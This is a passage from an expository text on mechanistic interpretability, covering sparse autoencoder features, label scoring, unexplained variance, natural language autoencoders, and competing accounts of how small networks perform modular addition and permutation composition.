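Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs of different sizes learn the same set of basic features. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs for Gemma 2, a larger model. They compared SAEs by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one and measuring whether the reconstruction improved.

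Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding features of this kind to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. One such feature responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's average error was 0.59 higher on text where this feature was active than on other text, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE.

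A larger dictionary is more complete, but its features are not always more basic. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE might learn six features and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. If all feature directions have length 1 and those for blue and square are perpendicular, the two features have a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. The single feature, whose direction lies halfway between them, needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the usual sparsity penalty is lower for the second. Training can therefore favour a "blue square" feature even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

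To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE learned to rebuild each direction using about four parts from a dictionary of 2,304. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five descriptions 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

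However, the parts explained only 55.47 per cent of the variation in the original directions, so they leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. The second SAE also has the same preference for sparse sums as the first. It shows that the Einstein direction is partly a sum of the directions for scientists and Germany, but not that the network builds Einstein out of them. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the basic units, and are unsure whether any exist. They advise researchers to try several SAE sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

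Under that advice, what researchers find depends partly on their purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly describe explanations as value-laden because the right level of detail depends on what the person wants to do. A feature for scientists may be enough to monitor a model for discussions of physics, but removing Einstein's biography from the model requires the feature for Einstein. A report that a network "has" either concept should therefore state the size of the dictionary.

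### The charge of biased sampling

Pierucci and colleagues argue that the published findings are a biased sample of what networks contain. Probes, contrasting prompts and Network Dissection all begin with a concept that people already have. SAEs do not, but researchers commonly judge them by whether people or language models can give their features coherent labels. Networks could represent an enormous variety of things, yet researchers keep finding familiar ones, a puzzle that Pierucci and colleagues compare to the Fermi paradox about extraterrestrial life. These findings would be less surprising if the methods mostly detected familiar things.

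Selective labelling and publication could have a large effect on the literature. Suppose researchers label and publish half of the familiar features in a network but only one in a hundred of the unfamiliar ones. Familiar features would then make up 98 per cent of the published ones if they were half of the network's features, and 99.8 per cent if they were nine-tenths. Because the literature would look almost the same in both cases, it would be very weak evidence of how many of the network's features were familiar.

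The charge does not show that the unfamiliar features exist. Language models learn from human text, so we should expect many familiar features even from an unbiased sample. The charge is also weaker for SAEs than for probes, because an SAE produces a complete list of its features, including those nobody managed to label. In the SAEs Paulo and Belrose checked, a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score alone does not distinguish unfamiliar features from noise or badly labelled features.

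Defenders of SAEs can also reply that SAEs have found features nobody was looking for. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, which encodes computer data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger SAE, this feature split into three, which responded to letters, to digits, and to base64 that encodes ordinary characters. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for the last of these. Hindupur and colleagues mention image-model features for the shadows of dogs and protein-model features that correlate with binding sites.

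This is a good reply to the claim that researchers find only what they look for, but a weaker one to Pierucci and colleagues, because each of these features entered the literature after someone recognised it. Programmers already knew about base64, and biologists already had the concept of a binding site. The examples show that SAEs can find features that researchers didn't expect, but not that the published findings go beyond human concepts.

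### Why no method can do without theory

Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that a method with no preconceptions, the obvious remedy for biased sampling, is not a coherent aim. Machine learning draws general conclusions from a limited number of cases, and as David Hume pointed out, no number of past sunrises guarantees another. Even counting past sunrises as repetitions of the same event requires a concept of sunrise.

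Andrews finds support in the "no free lunch" theorems of statistical learning theory, which say roughly that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible environments with equal weight. Suppose a learner has seen three 1s and must guess whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If all four-digit sequences are equally likely, 1110 is as likely as 1111, so no rule beats tossing a coin. To do better, the learner has to assume that some sequences are more likely than others. Andrews acknowledges that philosophers dispute what the theorems imply, but the example holds regardless of that dispute.

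Andrews also compares two uses of machine learning in biology. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, relies openly on theory. Its inputs include sequences from related proteins, because parts that change together during evolution are often in contact. Its training penalises shapes that violate the known geometry of chemical bonds. The other is a popular method that turns measurements of gene activity in hundreds of thousands of dimensions into a coloured two-dimensional map, and which its supporters have praised as free of human bias. In 2021, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter gave it data with a known shape, and the map hid that shape and showed groups that were not in the data.

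Two hand-picked cases cannot prove that openness about theory makes the difference between good and bad research, and AlphaFold had many other advantages. But the second case shows how a hidden assumption can produce a false discovery. Chari and Pachter caught it by testing the method on data for which they knew the answer, much as Heap and colleagues tested SAEs on untrained networks.

If Andrews is right, making assumptions is not in itself a flaw in SAEs. Andrews accepts a more modest rule, that researchers should not let their theory settle the question they are investigating. Researchers asking whether a network has concepts that people lack can assume that its features are sparse without breaking this rule, since human and non-human concepts could both be sparse. Discarding every feature without a good label would break it, because only familiar concepts would remain.

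## Checking a label and counting what it leaves out

An SAE's training doesn't reward features for being understandable to people, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. They usually collect the text that activates it most and look for what the examples have in common. The resulting label can be wrong, or it can describe the strongest activations correctly but miss most of the weaker ones. A partial label is harder to notice than a wrong one because it fits every example the researcher looked at.

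### Scoring a label

Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens. A researcher reads the 20 strongest cases, finds that they all come from contracts and statutes, and labels the feature "legal language". She has read only 0.2 per cent of the active tokens. When she draws 200 of them at random, only 60 come from legal texts, so the label covers about 30 per cent of the cases. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 24 and 36 per cent.

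The label also implies that the feature is inactive outside legal texts and active within them. To test this, the researcher draws 200 tokens on which the feature is inactive and finds that 10 come from legal texts. The label is correct for 30 per cent of the active tokens and 95 per cent of the inactive ones, an average of 62.5 per cent. Guessing would give 50. Researchers often mix the two samples, hide the activations and ask a person or a language model to pick out the active tokens using only the label. Neither sample should include the cases that suggested the label.

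Using equal numbers of active and inactive tokens stops a useless label from scoring well. Otherwise, someone who always predicted that the feature was inactive would be correct on about 99.9 per cent of the ten million tokens. But equal samples also hide how rare the feature is. The 5 per cent of inactive tokens that come from legal texts amount to about 500,000, so the feature is active on only 3,000 or so of about 503,000 legal tokens, or 0.6 per cent. This is still eight times its rate in other texts, so the association is real, but anyone who used it to predict when the feature is active would get many false positives.

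A different label may fit better. Suppose most of the 200 active tokens are words such as "unless" and "except", which are common in contracts but also appear in recipes and the rules of games. "Words that introduce an exception" might fit 170 of them. Since this sample suggested the new label, the researcher needs a fresh sample to score it, preferably with near misses such as "although" among the inactive tokens. If no label fits, the problem may be the feature itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking a network into parts, describing the parts and testing the descriptions. It notes that a failed test can mean the researcher needs to break the network up differently as well as change the descriptions.

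Coverage also depends on whether one counts tokens or adds up their activation. The legal tokens are 30 per cent of the total by count, but if the feature's average activation is 8 on them and 1 on the others, they account for 24,000 of a total activation of 31,000, or 77 per cent. Both figures are correct, and a report should state which it uses. Whether the weak activations can be ignored depends on what the network does with them, which no sample of text can show.

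### One direction, several meanings

The best-known case of a misleading label involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a particular neuron, or single unit. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described a character taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have labeled the neuron with that one pattern and had no reason to doubt the label.

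The team then had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top cases or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons but only 14 per cent of the random sets, so they were not seeing patterns in just any group of sentences. But they also found a pattern in the top sentences for 82 per cent of randomly chosen directions in activation space, which have no special role in the network.

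BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, so the group of sentences furthest along a direction differs from one dataset to the next. The team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

Some directions did carry meaning within a dataset. In each dataset, in roughly a quarter of the neuron-word pairs the team checked, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4 per cent of the pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. A label can therefore be accurate for one kind of text and fail for another, so it should be reported with the name of the dataset it was based on. Checking the label on a second dataset is a much better test than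 checking it on more examples from the first.

### Labels that language models write

Reading examples takes a long time, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces automated labelling to 2023 work on GPT-2 by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, which other researchers soon applied to SAE features. A language model proposes a label for a neuron, and the label's score depends on how well it predicts the neuron's activity in other text. Bills and colleagues warned that the score cannot distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something that merely accompanies it, so a label that scores well may fail when the data change, as the label for neuron 221 would.

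Automation makes it easy to score labels on random and inactive cases, and to label the features of a randomised copy of the network. Given Heap and colleagues' results, a high score is weak evidence about the network unless it is compared with scores from the randomised copy.

### Accurate labels for features that do nothing

A label can also describe a feature's activity almost perfectly while the feature makes no difference to the network. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found such features in small models they had trained on artificial languages with known grammars. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with each operator placed before its operands, so completing a sequence requires tracking how many more expressions it needs. One SAE feature was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression. Another,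 from a model trained on a simple fragment of English, was active only on adjectives.

The team then fixed each feature at a chosen value while the model wrote. If the model relied on the counting feature, setting it to its maximum should have made the model stop after one more expression. But when a sequence needed one, two, four or eight more expressions, the model wrote exactly that many, whether the feature was set to its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum. Changing the adjective feature had no visible effect on how many adjectives the model wrote or how often its sentences were grammatical.

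The model must keep some kind of count, because more than 99 per cent of the sequences it produces are valid. It presumably reads the count from some other part of the activations. If so, the SAE feature is not a representation by the definition used here, although a label score would not show this.

These models had only two layers, and interventions on features in large models often work. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Neither result shows how a different feature will behave, so researchers have to test each one.

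### How much an SAE leaves out

Even perfect labels for every feature would cover only what the SAE reconstructs. The usual measure of the rest is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²,

where *x* is an activation vector, *x̂* is its reconstruction and *x̄* is the average activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means that the SAE does no better than giving the average every time. The fraction of variance explained is 1 minus this number.

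Some researchers leave out *x̄* and divide by Σ‖*x*‖² instead. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) does this and points out the difference. The two versions can give very different results. Suppose every activation in a layer is the same fixed vector of length 10 plus a part that varies with the input and has an average squared length of 1. If the varying part averages to zero, an SAE that always returned the fixed vector would recover 100/101, or 99 per cent, of the squared length, though its output would contain no information about the input. A few tokens, including the first token of each text, can also dominate the sums. Their activations are ten to a hundred times longer than any others, so each counts for a hundred to ten thousand times as much.

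Subtracting the average does not remove every problem of this kind. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines DINOv2-base, an image network in which a single direction accounts for 96.2 per cent of the variance. An SAE trained on this network left only 1.3 per cent of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3 per cent of the variance in the other directions. Those directions make up just 3.8 per cent of the total, and 34.3 per cent of 3.8 per cent is about 1.3 per cent. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the SAE had captured nearly everything.

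Researchers can also measure the remainder by its effect on behaviour. They replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and see how much worse the network's predictions become. Menon and colleagues did this with their small models, which had originally produced valid output more than 99 per cent of the time. With their better settings, the English model still produced a grammatical sentence about 92 per cent of the time, but a model trained to match brackets produced a valid sequence only about half the time. Both figures are averages over SAEs of different sizes.

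### Structure in the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the size of the error was easy to predict, which it would not be if the error were small random inaccuracies. They defined the error as *x* − *x̂*, the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction of it, and fitted linear functions to predict it from *x*. They used about 150,000 activations from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models for fitting and another 97,000 for testing. The functions explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variation in the error's size, and between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error vector itself, depending on the SAE. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

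The linearly predictable part of the error probably includes features that a larger SAE would learn, since it shrinks as SAEs grow. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size across SAEs of very different sizes, as long as they used a similar number of features at a time. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the nonlinear error alone, the reconstructions were worse and the features were harder to interpret than those from the linear part. If the trend holds for still larger SAEs, adding features will never remove the nonlinear error. Some of this error comes from flaws in the SAE itself, but we would also expect this pattern if the network stored some information in forms that do not suit an SAE.

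When Engels and colleagues put the two parts into the calculation separately, each made the model's predictions worse roughly in proportion to its size. An earlier study by Wes Gurnee had found that SAE errors did more damage than random changes of the same size. Later studies instead compared the errors with steps in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and found no such gap. The errors are therefore about as disruptive as ordinary differences between inputs, which suggests that they are more than noise.

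### Turning activations into sentences

Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) use neither the dictionary nor separate labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of English, and a second copy to turn those paragraphs back into a vector. Training rewards the first copy for writing text from which the second can rebuild the original vector. The Anthropic team's NLAs for three Claude models recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations at one layer of each model.

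Šekrst and Geld argue that recovering 60 to 80 per cent of the variance does not show that people can put that much of the layer's content into words, because a text can identify an activation without describing what it does, much as a passport number identifies a traveller without describing her. If the text quotes the last few words of the input, for example, the second copy can rebuild much of the activation by reading those words. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which the second copy received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and still recovered 64 per cent of the variance. A full NLA that read activations from 12 positions recovered about 80 per cent, and its descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens on average. A standard NLA quoted only 2.8, so quoting the input probably explains less of its success.

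In a more troubling experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, researchers started one NLA off with entirely implausible statements and then trained it as usual. It rebuilt activations nearly as well as NLAs that had started with plausible statements, although 99.3 per cent of what it wrote was still implausible. Larger models may behave differently, but the result shows that good reconstruction does not require true descriptions.

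Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for some of these problems. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points made reconstruction only slightly worse, so little of the information was hidden in the exact wording. But their NLAs made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim that recurred over several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any one claim was true.

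The best evidence for NLAs comes from outside the reconstruction test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples. In another test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words throughout the description of an activation, then added the corresponding change to the model's activations. This changed the planned rhyme in the model's poem about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but argue that the edits cannot show whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

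The 20 to 40 per cent that the NLAs failed to recover is also a poor measure of what cannot be put into words, because each description was under 500 tokens long and reconstruction was still improving with further training. The descriptions were in readable English partly because the researchers first trained the first copy to imitate summaries that Claude had written, then penalised it for moving too far from that style. In some early runs without this preparation, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. An NLA does not need a fixed list of concepts, but its training still steers it towards familiar terms.

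### A small share with a large effect

A very different figure comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. They looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words itself. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*),

which measures how a small change to the activations *h* at one position *t* affects the last layer at the same position or a later one, *t*′. They averaged this over positions and a thousand prompts. Combining the result with the model's output step gave one direction for each token in the vocabulary, along which a change makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The "J-space" consists of the activations that one can build by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

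The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations. To test whether this small share mattered, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts from the result. They split the resulting vector into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and a part outside. Then they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. The new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the parts inside the J-space, but in only 5 per cent when they swapped the much larger parts outside, scaled to the same strength.

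The share of variance that part of a vector explains is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the model's behaviour. Six per cent of a concept's vector affected what the model reported far more than the other 94 per cent did. The larger part could matter more for other behaviour, because the model could still write fluently and understand its input when the researchers suppressed the J-space.

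The study also does not show that 90 per cent of a model's activity is beyond human concepts. The researchers obtained each vector by naming a familiar concept, so the part outside the J-space may hold familiar information in a form that the model doesn't use for reporting. In one test, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, it gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in its J-space. The word did appear when the model was asked which part of speech would come next. In the first case, the model used a familiar grammatical concept without being ready to name it. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, though the study describes extensions for longer phrases.

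The NLA figure of 60 to 80 per cent is the share of an activation that a trained translator can rebuild from a text. The J-space figure of at most 10 per cent is the share that the model is already disposed to express in words. The two figures therefore don't conflict, and neither measures how much of the activation people could understand.

### What the remainder might be

A remainder could be noise, material that a better dictionary would capture, familiar content in an unexpected form, or content that nobody has a name for. All four would add to the same unexplained variance, so researchers need a different test for each.

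To test whether the remainder is noise, a researcher can keep the reconstruction for one input and replace its remainder with the remainder from another. If the network's output hardly changes over a wide range of inputs, the remainder probably carries little that the network uses. This is a fairer test than deleting the remainder, which may produce activations unlike any the network normally has. The range has to be wide because a remainder that is irrelevant to most texts could still affect a rare decision.

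Researchers can detect a poor dictionary by training larger SAEs, using different seeds or choosing a design with different assumptions, then checking whether the remainder shrinks and whether the new features have labels that pass. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much a change in training can matter. At the twelfth layer of Pythia-1.4B, SAEs trained from different seeds shared only 8 per cent of their top 50 features. They shared 92 per cent when the dominant direction bypassed the SAE, so that the dictionary no longer had to reconstruct it. Some of the disagreement between seeds that Paulo and Belrose reported may have a similar cause, though they compared whole dictionaries rather than the top 50 features.

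Researchers can look for familiar content in what an SAE leaves out by training probes on that remainder alone, including probes that can detect curved shapes such as the circle of weekdays. If a probe predicts the day of the week from the remainder much better than it predicts random labels, the remainder contains that information. An intervention can then show whether the network uses it. Probing finds only the properties that researchers think to test for.

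The case for unnamed content depends partly on ruling out other explanations. A good candidate would reappear across different seeds and SAE designs, and altering it would change the model's output. Every proposed label would fail on held-out cases, and probes for familiar properties would not account for it. A candidate that passed these tests would meet Pierucci and colleagues' standard for locating a representation before anyone can interpret it. The conclusion would still be provisional, since a specialist might already have a name for the content.

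## Rival readings of the same network: the case of arithmetic

Researchers understand some small networks almost completely, because each network does one simple calculation and they can test every possible input. But they still disagree about how to describe these networks, even when they have the same weights and outputs. The best-studied task is addition modulo a number *p*, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by *p*. People do this with *p* = 12 when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

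### Adding by turning

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add modulo 113. The network first turns each number into a vector, and they found that these vectors placed the numbers around circles. On one circle, the number *a* has the coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. Adding 113 to a number moves it through *k* full turns and back to the same point, so numbers with the same remainder after division by 113 share a point.

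To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles. The standard trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*,

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.

The network then scores every candidate answer *c* with a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos *wc* + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin *wc*.

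This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with *k* = 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees, which puts 5 at (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 at (−0.901, −0.434). The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The point (−0.223, 0.975) is the position of 2, which is the correct answer because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest score less than zero.

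The gap between the best answer and the next best is 0.38 here, but it shrinks to about 0.0015 with 113 numbers on a circle. Using several circles widens the gap. In the smaller example, if we add the scores from a second circle with *k* = 2, the right answer scores 2 and the next best answers score 0.40, so the gap grows from 0.38 to 1.60. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

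### The evidence from weights, ablations and training

Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so the informative result is how few waves the network's vectors need. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had a substantial presence in the vectors, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. The weights that turn the hidden units' activations into scores were almost exactly sums of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formula above, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. A network that had memorised its answers would probably have spread its weights over many frequencies, so this analysis, like Millikan's, could have produced evidence against the theory behind it.

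Nanda and colleagues then removed frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much higher. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others at once cut the loss by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten directions corresponding to the five frequencies from the hidden activations, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the loss of about 4.73 for a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

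The theory also revealed a gradual change during training that nobody could have seen in the accuracy figures. The network trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it failed on new pairs until around 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and it looks like a sudden discovery. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network depended on the five frequencies at each stage of training, which they could do only because they already knew which frequencies to follow. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circular method, while its performance on both old and new pairs hardly changed. It then shed what it had memorised, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped.

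### A familiar method that is easy to miss

These representations are familiar rather than learnable or alien, the other two grades, because an existing concept, the angle, describes them adequately. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a study of how such networks train, compares the method to the way people read a clock. Nobody adds by multiplying cosines, but anyone who knows trigonometry can use the formula to predict the network's scores for a new pair of inputs.

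A researcher who didn't know that mathematics might have graded them differently. Suppose she studied a direction whose activation followed a cosine wave of frequency 42, and listed the numbers that activated it most. The top five would be 0, 35, 43, 70 and 78, which have nothing obvious in common. She would learn from interventions that the direction mattered, so she would have located a representation, but she would be unable to interpret it and might suspect that it was alien. On the circle, though, the five numbers are neighbours. For example, 35 × 42 is 1,470, one more than 13 × 113, so 35 sits right next to 0.

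She might still have found the waves. When Nanda and colleagues plotted activations for every pair of inputs, the plots showed repeating patterns, which she could have taken to a mathematician. The waves could also be found without starting from a trained network. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Andrey Gromov worked out mathematically which weights would solve the task in a simpler network, and the solution consisted of waves. Training such networks also produced periodic weights. This is good evidence that the waves are in the networks and are not just a product of using Fourier analysis to look for them.

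### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that place numbers on circles can combine them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformer designs trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which lets a transformer vary how much it draws on each part of its input, and the other had fixed attention. They concluded that the first used the method described above, which they called the clock, and that the second used a new method, the pizza.

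A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 12 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all come to 1. The midpoint of each pair lies in the direction halfway between 12 and 1, at distances of 0.97, 0.71 and 0.26 from the centre if the face has a radius of 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies in the opposite direction. The line on which the midpoint falls therefore gives the answer, provided the network treats opposite directions alike. It can do this with an absolute value, which is easier for these networks to compute than the products a clock network needs. The regions belonging to each answer look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

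For one circle, the two methods predict different scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It falls to zero for numbers on opposite sides of the face, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. These pairs have different sums but the same midpoint, the centre. So a pizza network with only one circle should fail on pairs that are nearly opposite, whereas a clock network's accuracy should not depend on how far apart the numbers are.

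Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting the networks' vectors down to a single circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and to zero when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. The ordinary network showed no such dependence on the difference. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Zhong and colleagues also measured how a small change to each number's vector would affect a score. The two effects should match in a network that uses the pizza method, because averaging treats the two numbers alike. Their similarity was 0.99 in the fixed-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

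These are good tests, because either network could have failed them. But the comparison covers only some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. They excluded those whose vectors did not form nearly perfect circles, which left only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the excluded networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these for later. The standard was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used much the same methods. Even so, the clock and the pizza alone give an overly tidy picture of what networks learn from this task.

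### Two algorithms or one

Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams dispute, in different ways, that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of a procedure resembling the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave a given remainder form an evenly spaced set, called a coset, and the answer is the number below 91 that is in both sets.

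In addition modulo 66, a unit that follows a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it responds the same way to all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6. A prime such as 59 cannot be split up this way, but a wave is still high for a group of numbers close together on its circle, like the five in the example above. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Several groups from different circles overlap at only one answer. In networks with one to four layers, they replaced the units' activity with simple formulas made of waves, and the networks still got every answer right over a wide range of training settings. With 66, the networks also tended to use frequencies that divide it, as one would expect from the theorem.

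McCracken and colleagues say that one abstract algorithm can have quite different implementations, just as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. So even if their account is right, there could be a real difference in how clocks and pizzas implement the algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that difference too. They start from the finding that the input to a first-layer hidden unit is roughly

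cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ),

where the shifts φ and ψ vary from unit to unit. They prove that if the two shifts are equal in every unit, the units that share a frequency jointly represent the points of a disc, which are the pizza's midpoints up to scale. If the shifts are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the single circle that a clock requires.

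They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in these inputs, and the points formed a disc. So the network that Zhong and colleagues had described as a clock contained the pizza's midpoints. The activity of its hidden units also depended on how far apart the two numbers were, which was supposed to be a distinguishing feature of a pizza.

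This result refutes a sharp division into two kinds of network, but the networks still differ. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran the test of matching effects on their own networks, those with ordinary attention differed strongly as a group from those with fixed attention, although individual networks overlapped. They also report that ordinary attention lets a few first-layer units respond directly to *a* + *b*, as units in the clock algorithm would. The best description of the ordinary networks may be that they mostly use the pizza algorithm, with a little of the clock algorithm.

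The teams also measured different stages of the network. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on scores and how they respond to changes in the vectors, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at what enters the hidden units. Both teams accept the circles, which weight analysis and interventions support independently, much as Hacking recommended for microscopes. They disagree about the next step, where the evidence from the two stages is harder to combine.

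### Rearranging five books

A related dispute concerns a harder task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five books on a shelf, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 120. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine like this a group. Modular addition also forms a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two rearrangements, *a* and *b*, and output the combined one.

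They proposed that the networks use group representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. A network would look up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiply them, and give each candidate *c* a score that is highest when *c* is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the clock is a special case of this method.

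A five-by-five matrix of 0s and 1s can represent a rearrangement of the five books, with a 1 in row *j* of column *i* if the rearrangement moves book *i* to place *j*. Removing a constant part from this matrix gives what mathematicians call the standard representation. Under this representation, a candidate's score is the number of books it puts in the right place, minus 1, so the right answer scores 4 and one with two books swapped scores 2.

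In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, this score and another based on whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps explained 84.8 per cent of the variance. Keeping only those two components cut the loss on new examples by 70 per cent. The researchers could also recover the matrix for the combined rearrangement from the hidden units. Networks trained from different random seeds shared this general method but learned different sets of group representations.

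In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same problem. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team trained networks under identical conditions but found circuits based on cosets, which refuted the claim that networks generally use group representations. One kind of coset here is the set of all 24 rearrangements that move a particular book to a particular place.

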